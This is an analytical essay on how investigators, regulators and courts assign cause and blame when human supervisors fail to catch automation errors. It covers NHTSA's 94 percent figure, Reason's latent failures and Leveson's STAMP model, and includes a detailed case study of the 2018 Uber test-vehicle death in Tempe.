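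But no rule requires the NTSB to rank causes this way, and its members sometimes disagree. Aerossurance quotes one member, Robert Sumwalt, who said it was "just wrong" for a draft to make a pilot the "primary factor". The final version did not name the crew's actions. After two aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, the NTSB named the pilots' behaviour, but one member dissented and faulted the air traffic control system. Green recounts that the NTSB later issued a new finding that matched the dissent. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide its factory workers with adequate training, guidance and oversight.

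### The critical reason and the 94 percent figure

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for road vehicles, has used the term "critical reason" in its crash statistics for the immediate reason for the last event before a crash became unavoidable. The well-known claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes comes from this measure.

The 94 percent figure comes from a two-page note, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million. For each crash they recorded how the vehicle was moving beforehand, the critical event that led to the first impact, the critical reason for that event, and any associated factors. For example, if a driver looked at a phone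 and drifted into oncoming traffic on an unlit road, the drift would be the critical event and the distraction the critical reason. The darkness could be recorded only as an associated factor, and the figure leaves those out.

The researchers normally assigned one critical reason per crash: the driver in 94 percent of crashes (±2.2 points), the vehicle in 2 percent, and the environment in another 2 percent. In the rest, the reason was unknown. Under this single-label coding, the label goes to whatever failed last, which in a car is nearly always the driver. Road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. Vehicle faults were hard to find because the researchers mostly inspected only the outside of the vehicles.

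NHTSA warned in the note that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. The warning is less convincing because the same note sorts the drivers' critical reasons into "recognition errors" (41 percent), "decision errors" (33 percent) and so on. Green reasonably asks how someone can commit an error without having done something wrong.

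NHTSA itself ignored the warning. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) quotes NHTSA official Jack Danielson telling Congress in 2017 that over 90 percent of serious crashes were "due to human choice and error". Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* (January 2022) reported that a section of NHTSA's website promoting automated vehicles attributed 94 percent of serious crashes to human error. A Maine resident attached NHTSA's note to written testimony for the state legislature, arguing that vehicle safety inspections were of no proven use because mechanical failure caused only 2 percent of accidents, although the researchers behind that figure had barely inspected the vehicles.

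The "Homendy" in that headline is Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair. Days after she publicly criticised the figure, NHTSA removed it from its materials. In Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she objected that the statistic was "almost letting everybody else off the hook", including planners, engineers and regulators. She also complained that developers of automated vehicles were using it to suggest their cars would fix the problem. Replacing the driver would prevent 94 percent of crashes only if the automated system never failed in those situations and caused no new crashes.

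The survey ended years before carmakers sold the partial automation now on the road. If researchers applied the survey's definition to these cars, they would probably attribute almost every missed takeover to the driver, because the driver's failure to intervene comes after the car's failure to detect the obstacle.

### Where to stop

Lawyers and investigators often use the "but for" test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test is good at excluding irrelevant facts, but it does not distinguish among necessary conditions, and an accident usually has many.

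The forklift accident in the hypothetical warehouse had at least five causes, assuming Dana would have pressed the stop button if she had been looking at the right screen.

| Condition | When it arose | Unusual that night? | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads clear plastic film | Before the forklift arrived | No | Manufacturer |
| No alarm when a forklift fails to slow | Before the forklift arrived | No | Manufacturer or warehouse |
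| One supervisor for eight forklifts | About a year earlier | No | Warehouse managers |
| Pallet wrapped in clear film | Hours earlier | Yes | Packing staff |
| Supervisor reading a message | Seconds earlier | Perhaps | Dana |

To pick one, the investigator needs another criterion. An investigator who chooses the cause closest in time would name the message. One who chooses what was abnormal would name the plastic film, and possibly the message too. If the criterion is who could correct the problem, the answer depends on who is asking, because the warehouse can reassign screens tomorrow but cannot rewrite the manufacturer's software.

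Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, used the term "stop-rule" for the point at which an analyst stops looking for earlier causes. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, he argued that identifying causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic rule of this kind. In a related paper from 1990, he described three places where analysts tend to stop: where the information runs out, where they reach a familiar abnormal event that seems to explain the rest, and where they find something they know how to fix. A finding of "operator inattentive" can meet all three conditions, because the operator's reasons are hard to recover, inattention is a familiar explanation, and employers know how to issue a warning.

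*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research showing that people judge an event to be more of a cause when it is abnormal, meaning that it violates a statistical norm (it rarely happens) or a moral one (it should not happen). A bad staffing arrangement is present on every uneventful night, so it comes to look like part of the background, while the supervisor's lapse looks like the thing that changed. But the lapse may have been just as common. Dana may have read messages on fifty earlier nights when no forklift went wrong, and nobody would know unless the warehouse recorded ordinary shifts and somebody watched the recordings.

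### Hindsight

To apply the but-for test, the investigator must also imagine what an attentive supervisor would have noticed, while already knowing how things turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement. His participants read a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which listed four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of the other four groups that a different one of the outcomes had occurred. Everyone then estimated, from the passage, how likely each outcome had been.

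People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it about 57 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still rated the outcome they had heard as more likely.

To someone who knows that the forklift will hit the pallet, its failure to slow down looks like four seconds of obvious warning, but even if Dana had been looking, she would have seen only a forklift that might be about to brake a little late. A better check would be to mix the recording with others in which nothing goes wrong, show them all to supervisors who don't know which is which, and count how many would have pressed the button. Even this would overestimate how well supervisors do at work, because those in the test would be expecting it and would not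 be in their twelfth week on the job.

Fischhoff's participants judged probability, not blame. But the two are connected, because a supervisor who missed an obvious danger seems more negligent than one who missed an ambiguous sign.

### Blame when the human and the machine both err

Awad and colleagues studied blame directly in five experiments. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to monitor the main driver and correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the main driver stayed on a course that would kill a pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into the pedestrian. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and, in the early experiments, for having caused the death.

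When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, human or not. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points. When both made one, the human got more. The gap varied a great deal from study to study:

| Study | Participants | Material | Human's rating minus machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of two-driver cars | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions of human-machine cars | 17.5 |
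| 3 | 389 | Drivers choose between hitting one person and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Repeat of study 4 with a representative US sample | 2.6 |

The human's presence seems to have reduced how much people blamed the machine. In the first study, a machine acting as main driver scored 57 for blame when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases. Whether the human was the main driver or the backup made only a small and inconsistent difference, which counts against the idea that people simply blame whoever had the last chance to act.

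Awad and colleagues conclude that juries might be too lenient with manufacturers, and they call for safety standards set by regulation. Their largest and most representative study gives only modest support for the conclusion about juries. The gap of 2.6 points in 100 is statistically reliable and went in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but it seems unlikely to decide many trials.

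In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues divided 250 participants among five versions of a crash in which a car suddenly signals its driver to take over and the driver fails to do so. In one version the driver was paying full attention. In the others the driver had been inattentive for a short or a long time, either by choice (looking for a podcast, for example) or because their mind had wandered.

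In every version the driver got most of the blame, about 65 points more than the car and 56 points more than the manufacturer on a 100-point scale. Participants understood that inattentive drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame drivers less when they thought them less able to avoid it. Whether the driver had chosen to look away also made no reliable difference. Most people do not seem to follow the idea, defended by Sterz and colleagues, that responsibility depends on having real control.

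Other experiments appear to find the opposite. Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver When Accidents Happen* describes work by Peng Liu and co-workers at Tianjin University, whose participants assigned more blame when automation caused a crash than when a human driver did. But Liu compared separate crashes, each with one party at fault, whereas after a missed intervention people have to divide the blame for a single crash between the automation and its human supervisor.

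People can also hold a human more responsible for a shared mistake when the teammate is an AI than when it is another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found this in four experiments with 1,801 participants, even when participants imagined themselves as the human. The difference may disappear where neither agent supervises the other. In two of the three studies in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, with no difference between humans and machines.

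All these participants were members of the public reading about invented events. They resemble jurors and newspaper readers more than they resemble professional investigators, who have data from the vehicle and months to work on a case.

### Looking further back

After several disasters in the 1980s, safety researchers concluded that investigations should not stop at the last act before an accident. James Reason, whose types of error appear in many incident forms, offered the most influential alternative. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations that do immediate harm, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose harmful effects stay dormant until something triggers them. He later called the latter latent conditions. An accident needs several such factors at once,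 each "necessary but singly insufficient".

Reason described accidents as developing in stages. Senior managers make a poor decision, usually about money, people or time. Line managers turn it into understaffing, bad schedules or poor training. These create psychological preconditions, such as tiredness or haste, which make unsafe acts more likely. An unsafe act does harm if the defences meant to contain it have gaps.

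One of Reason's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and an investigator could have named that as the cause and looked no further. The crew were also overworked and too few, management was pressing them to keep to a tight schedule, and the bridge had no indicator to show the captain whether the doors were shut. Punishing the crewman would not have given the next captain a way to check the doors from the bridge.

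Reason supported the argument with data from the nuclear industry. An analysis of 180 events reported in 1983 and 1984 had identified 387 root causes, and Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them, compared with NHTSA's 94 percent. Some of the gap must be due to differences between nuclear plants and cars, but the counting rule matters too. The analysts had classed 52 percent of root causes as "human performance problems" and 16 percent of those as failures to follow procedures, which gives about 8 percent of the total. Reason therefore seems to have attributed mistakes due to poor training or badly written procedures to the organisation, while NHTSA's researchers would have attributed them to the person at the controls.

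Reason compared latent failures to pathogens in the body, but admitted that the metaphor's terms were "still unacceptably vague". He wrote that the metaphor would have little value if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident. Australia's transport investigators nevertheless used his model from the early 1990s until at least 2005, according to RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, Germany.

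Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wanted to replace the chain of events altogether with a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) presents it alongside diagrams of safety control structures. In STAMP, safety is a matter of control. Regulators constrain companies, companies constrain their managers, managers constrain operators, and operators and software constrain the machine. Each controller needs feedback from the level below and a reasonably accurate picture of it. An accident occurs when the structure fails to enforce a limit needed for safety, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

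CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for applying the model to an accident. In the forklift case it would go roughly like this:

1. Define the system, the hazard and the limit that should have held. Here, a forklift must not drive into a load.
2. Draw the control structure, from the manufacturer and the warehouse managers down to Dana, the software and the forklift.
3. For each controller, establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. Dana had eight video feeds and eleven weeks of evidence that the forklift would brake.
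4. Look for problems that span the whole structure. Perhaps the manufacturer knew about clear film and had no routine way to tell its customers.
5. Recommend changes at every level where control was weak.

CAST doesn't rank the causes it finds, so it doesn't produce a probable cause. This makes it useful to safety engineers but awkward for anyone who has to enter a single cause on a form. It also doesn't remove the stopping problem, because the analyst still decides in the first two steps where the system ends, and two analysts may well decide differently.

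Sidney Dekker, the critic of "complacency", starts from the supervisor's point of view. In what he calls the old view, a system is safe until somebody does something wrong. Green traces this view to H. W. Heinrich, who concluded in the 1920s from 75,000 industrial accidents that unsafe acts caused 88 percent of them. In Dekker's new view, human error is a consequence of how the system works, so finding an error is the start of the investigation. Investigators should then ask why the action seemed reasonable just beforehand, rather than why the person did not act differently. This question partly guards against hindsight, because to answer it investigators must reconstruct what the person could see and expect.

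The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish focuses on who benefits when the operator is blamed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses her term "moral crumple zone", which describes how excessive responsibility falls on the nearest human operator. Elish argues that control over an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, but people still follow law and custom in looking for one person who was in charge. They blame the operator, who is visible, was present, and had at least nominal control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

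During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control room light showed only that the system had sent a relief valve the order to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was still open. Operator error was nevertheless the main theme of many accounts of the accident.

The experiments on blame fit the first half of Elish's argument quite well, particularly Beckers and colleagues' finding that people still blame drivers whom they consider less able to respond. It is less clear whether blaming the operator shields the company. The mock-juror study cites research in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm done by machines, so a company may escape moral blame and still have to pay a large sum.

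### The case for naming the last act

Investigators who name the last act as the cause can defend the choice because they can usually verify the act. A camera or a data log records where the supervisor was looking and when they touched the brake, but no log records a poor safety culture taking effect on a particular night. To name the culture as a cause, an investigator might have to argue that a better one would have changed the staffing, that different staffing would have changed the supervisor's habits, that with those habits the supervisor would have been watching at the right moment, and that watching would have prevented the accident. If each of these four steps is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent.

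But blaming the supervisor also requires the last of those steps, because a video can prove that someone looked away without proving that looking would have helped.

Accountability is another reason for naming the person's error. Although Homendy objects to the 94 percent figure, she told Streetsblog USA that individuals "do have a responsibility to make the right decision for safety". A test driver accepts a duty that pedestrians rely on, though they never agreed to do so. If every lapse is blamed on circumstances, that duty means very little. But this argument concerns what courts and employers should do, and under its own rules the NTSB is supposed to leave such questions alone.

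Naming the act can also prevent a repetition quickly. A warehouse can ban phones in the control room within a day, while redesigning the vision system might take two years. Reason thought most fixes aimed at a single act were futile because the next unsafe act will be different, and he called the habit of chasing them "tokenism". He made an exception for acts that recur in a recognisable form, such as failing to wear safety equipment. Looking at a phone while supervising a machine probably qualifies.

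Systemic accounts have a problem too, because investigators can extend them without limit. They can trace the warehouse manager's actions to a budget, the budget to pressure from a competitor, and that pressure to customers who want their parcels tomorrow. Homendy's remark in the same interview that "everybody shares the responsibility" may be true, but a regulator could not do much with it.

An account that explains everybody's behaviour may excuse recklessness. Dekker asks why an action seemed reasonable, and nearly everyone has an answer, including the driver who had four drinks and felt fine. Reason's later work includes a substitution test for such cases, in which investigators ask whether other people with the same training, in the same position, would probably have done the same thing. If so, blaming the individual is unlikely to achieve much. But the test measures what is common,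 which is not always acceptable, and a crew who all drink on duty would pass it. The test works better for inattention, and an employer can often apply it with recordings it already has. If most of the warehouse's supervisors are reading messages by their twelfth week, replacing Dana won't help, but if she is the only one, the shift manager who wrote "operator inattentive" was probably right.

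## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Its supervisor, test operator Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and had been looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

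Investigators had unusually extensive evidence about this missed intervention. The car logged what its sensors detected, separate cameras filmed the road and Vasquez, and a streaming service had records of what her phone was playing. Police, federal investigators and prosecutors used much the same evidence but had different questions to answer and named different failures.

### The last 5.6 seconds

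The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of what the software did.

The software first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary.

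Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road, and a second or two of past positions would have shown where she was heading, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarding them.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
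| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it to assign the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Because she was not near one, even if the software had classified her correctly, it would have had to track her as a pedestrian for long enough to infer from her speed that she was crossing.

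At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. The situation now counted as an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before acting in an emergency, a delay it called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the emergency began.

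The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if braking within its limits could prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe. It was too late to prevent this collision within those limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

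Removing the delay alone would not have been enough, because braking needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared at the permitted rate, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the emergency began. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. It had some grounds for this worry, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind.

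About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The crash alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

### The safeguards around the operator

Uber relied on Vasquez to catch the software's mistakes, and it had removed or neglected most of the safeguards that might have caught hers.

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

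Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, and its pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had fixed the technical conflict by changing its radars' frequency, and it left Volvo's system on.

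Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes simpler to enter, gave both jobs to a single operator, and used the spare staff to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this change added to the operator's work and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to look up. Green's *Death By Uber 1* reports that at least one Uber supervisor asked for the second person back a few days before the crash, after cars with a lone operator kept returning with damage.

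Each car still had a camera facing the operator, so Uber could have applied Reason's substitution test by checking whether other operators behaved as Vasquez did. Managers told the NTSB that they seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing, so nobody can tell how often a check found a violation.

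The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no reprimands and had received an award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor, so it seems to have been feasible to check a sample of recordings regularly. The centre had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations filled that role without experience in safety management.

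Vasquez also knew the route well. It was an 11.2-mile loop that she had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode, according to the NTSB. (Green counts 72 earlier laps and the fatal one as the 73rd.) Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the loop. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, but the software being tested did not account for them.

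### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

To judge whether Vasquez's inattention mattered, investigators had to estimate what would have happened if she had been watching. The distance a car needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The NTSB used a speed of 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. Police tests showed that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so it needed about 70 feet to stop once the brakes were fully on.

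When the car's radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 350 feet away and leaving a curve. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her then, because drivers do not usually look outside their lane on a bend. It thought a better starting point for judging the driver's reaction was 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and the car was 243 feet from where it hit her. The table below also includes a much shorter distance that the Tempe police derived, and assumes that the driver brakes fully after reacting.

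| Distance when the driver starts to react | Reaction time 0.9 s | Reaction time 1.5 s | Reaction time 2.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 feet (radar detects Herzberg) | Stops 222 feet short | Stops 183 feet short | Stops 125 feet short |
| 243 feet (road straightens) | Stops 115 feet short | Stops 76 feet short | Stops 18 feet short |
| 143 feet (police estimate) | Stops 15 feet short | Hits at 26 mph | Hits at 44 mph |

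A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is a common allowance for an alert driver. From 243 feet, that driver stops with room to spare.

The NTSB calculated that the driver had 1.9 seconds after entering the straight, or 3.5 seconds after the radar's first detection, to begin maximum braking. It appears to have subtracted the whole braking time, about two seconds, from the time to impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance, so the formula gives about 2.7 and 4.3 seconds.

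The car could have missed Herzberg by slowing down, without stopping. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which would have taken less than half a second at her walking pace. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds from the 243-foot mark could have gained that time by braking at about a quarter of g, roughly as hard as for a red light. Someone who saw only a vague shape might well have slowed that much.

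Vasquez looked up about a second before impact, when the car was already too close to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Marc Green, the human-factors consultant who also criticised the NTSB's choice of cause, disagrees. Much of his case concerns the police reconstruction, in which a Tempe officer driving the test car towards another officer, who stood in the road with a bicycle, could see her from 637 feet. The police then reduced this distance to 143 feet to allow for drivers who see less well and do not expect anyone there. A car travelling at 44 mph covers that distance in 2.2 seconds. The police compared this with a reaction time of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds and judged the crash avoidable.

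In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green objects that the officer stood in the wrong place. When Herzberg was at that spot, about 22 feet from the point of impact, the car was only about 220 feet away. (Green gives 323 feet, apparently a multiplication error.) When the car was 637 feet away, she had probably not yet stepped off the central reservation. Green also objects that the police took their correction factors from a footnote without knowing what experiments they were based on. The 2.2 seconds before impact must cover both reacting and braking. Braking takes up 70 of the police's 143 feet, which leaves a driver only 1.1 seconds to react, less than the upper end of the police's own range of reaction times.

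His next step is weaker. He takes the police's corrections for how far people can see, applies them to the NTSB's 350 feet, and gets less than 80 feet, which leaves practically no time to react. The corrections make little sense here because 350 feet was the car's distance from Herzberg when the radar detected her, not the greatest distance at which someone could see her. The NTSB established that nothing blocked the view from that point.

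Green's best argument for late detection is that a pedestrian on course to collide with a car stays at almost the same angle from the driver's line of sight, and so barely seems to move. The pedestrian also looks small until the last half to three-quarters of a second, when she suddenly seems to grow. Herzberg wore dark clothes, approached from the left while headlamps point slightly right, and crossed where a driver would not expect anyone. But when the road straightened, she was only about six degrees from straight ahead, roughly the width of three or four fingers at arm's length. The NTSB placed her within the area that an attentive driver normally scans.

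Green also argues that standards for ordinary drivers do not apply to people supervising automation. In *Death By Uber 3*, he cites a simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which a vehicle entered from the left. Manual drivers responded in about 0.9 seconds, and supervisors of a highly automated car in about 2.4 seconds. In the table, even the slower reaction is fast enough to avoid hitting Herzberg from 243 feet, but only if it begins as soon as the road straightens. A supervisor who noticed her one second later would have hit her.

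Green concludes that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". His evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, and he concedes elsewhere that her chances would have been better if she had been watching. AZ Bike Law's *Report Uber driver streaming Hulu prior to deadly self-driving crash in Tempe* quotes the police view that the crash was "entirely avoidable", which is too strong in the other direction. The numbers best fit the NTSB's view that her attention would "likely" have made a difference.

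### The phone

Uber's rules banned phones, and using one while operating a car was grounds for dismissal. The NTSB found that Vasquez took a phone from her backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. Her streaming account played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., including all 39 minutes on public roads. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time, more than ten minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same part of Mill Avenue one lap before the crash. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

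The Tempe police released a 318-page report in June 2018. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) summarised the police allegation that the show had distracted the driver and that she looked up only half a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that she looked up about one second before impact.

On one reading of this evidence, she deliberately broke a rule that protected other people. The show was playing before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why she started it. The vigilance experiments are also a poor match for her case, because their participants were trying to pay attention.

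The other reading is that Uber should have expected operators to look away. They spent months alone at night watching a car that rarely needed them, with little chance that anyone would check on them. The NTSB called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Green, like Dekker and Hollnagel, considers that explanation circular. He asks instead what had made Vasquez comfortable looking away, and points to the uneventful laps. The recordings could have helped to settle this. If her glances had grown longer between October and March, the job was probably changing her behaviour, but if she had been looking down for a third of the time from her first week alone, her own habits would be the likelier explanation.

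The two readings are compatible, since a violation can be both deliberate and predictable. An employer that identifies 18 people breaking the same rule in less than a year has reason to expect that others will break it too.

Vasquez has given a different account of what she was looking at. She first told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log shows no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show. ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reports their claim that she was monitoring work-related chat messages on her work phone.

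This later version is hard to rule out. The streaming records prove that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it, and the camera footage could not show which screen was in the console. But this version conflicts with what she told investigators, and the NTSB's list of an operator's duties does not include reading chat messages, although Green accepts that this was part of the job.

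The remedy depends on which phone Vasquez was looking at. If she was watching television, Uber needed to enforce its ban, but if she was reading messages from work, it needed to stop sending them to people who were supposed to be watching the road. The stopping distances are the same either way, since her eyes were off the road.

### What each body concluded

| Body | Task | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
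| Tempe police, June 2018 | Reconstruct the crash for prosecutors | Vasquez was distracted, and the crash was avoidable |
| Yavapai County Attorney, March 2019 | Decide whether to prosecute Uber | No basis for criminal liability |
| NTSB, November 2019 | Determine the cause and recommend changes | Vasquez's failure to monitor was the probable cause, with contributing factors at Uber and elsewhere |
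| Maricopa County prosecutors, September 2020 | Decide whether to prosecute Vasquez | Charged her with negligent homicide |
| Maricopa County Superior Court, July 2023 | Accept or reject a plea agreement | Endangerment, with three years' supervised probation |

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

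Prosecutors in Yavapai County had handled the decision on whether to charge Uber because those in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a possible conflict of interest. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. Vasquez was the only party to face criminal charges.

Vasquez's lawyers tried to have the indictment sent back to the grand jury. They argued that jurors had indicted her without hearing critical information, as Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* reports. Negligent homicide carried a prison sentence of at least one year, according to Scripps News. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st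 death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). If she completed the probation, the court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour.

Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, so the plea did not settle which phone Vasquez was looking at or whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg.

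### Was the human simply blamed?

The criminal courts treated the death largely as human error, while the NTSB's investigation focused more on Uber. Of its 19 findings, two concern Vasquez's inattention and eleven concern Uber, though three of those are favourable findings about changes the company made after the crash. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described the collision as the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

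The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a written statement criticising Vasquez, Uber and NHTSA. He repeated a version of the 94 percent figure, noted that Vasquez knew about the phone ban, and attributed her behaviour to complacency after 73 successful trips. He also called Uber's managers complacent, because they had taken the second person out of the car when everything was going well. He faulted Uber for installing cameras that nobody monitored, and NHTSA for not giving the states firmer leadership.

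The NTSB's ranking is harder to defend. Green points out that if the NTSB picked the failure nearest the crash, Herzberg's step into the car's lane and the software's failure to predict it were just as near. The official cause statement lists her crossing as a contributing factor and omits the software's classification errors, although the findings mention them. If the criterion was who had the best opportunity to prevent the death, Green would put Uber and Herzberg ahead of Vasquez. Uber had months to add safeguards, and Herzberg could have waited for the car to pass. The NTSB did not explain why it ranked only the operator's failure first.

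Macrae's study does not rank the causes of the crash. Macrae, a safety researcher at the University of Nottingham, coded 48 public documents, including NTSB files, Uber's own reports and detailed news stories, and grouped the patterns of failure as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The study includes several details that are not in the NTSB's cause statement. Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, and operators who spotted a safety problem could not halt testing. Some drivers reportedly felt pressure to cover as many miles as possible. After California revoked its cars' registrations, Uber had come to Arizona partly because the state regulated so little.

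The study's wide scope allows it to explain how so many weaknesses came to exist at once, but not to show how much each contributed to this death. Macrae designed the coding around existing theories of organisational accidents, so organisational causes were likely to feature heavily. Much of the evidence also came from the NTSB, whose investigators looked beyond Vasquez's conduct and recorded Uber's staffing changes, drug-testing lapses and radar frequencies.

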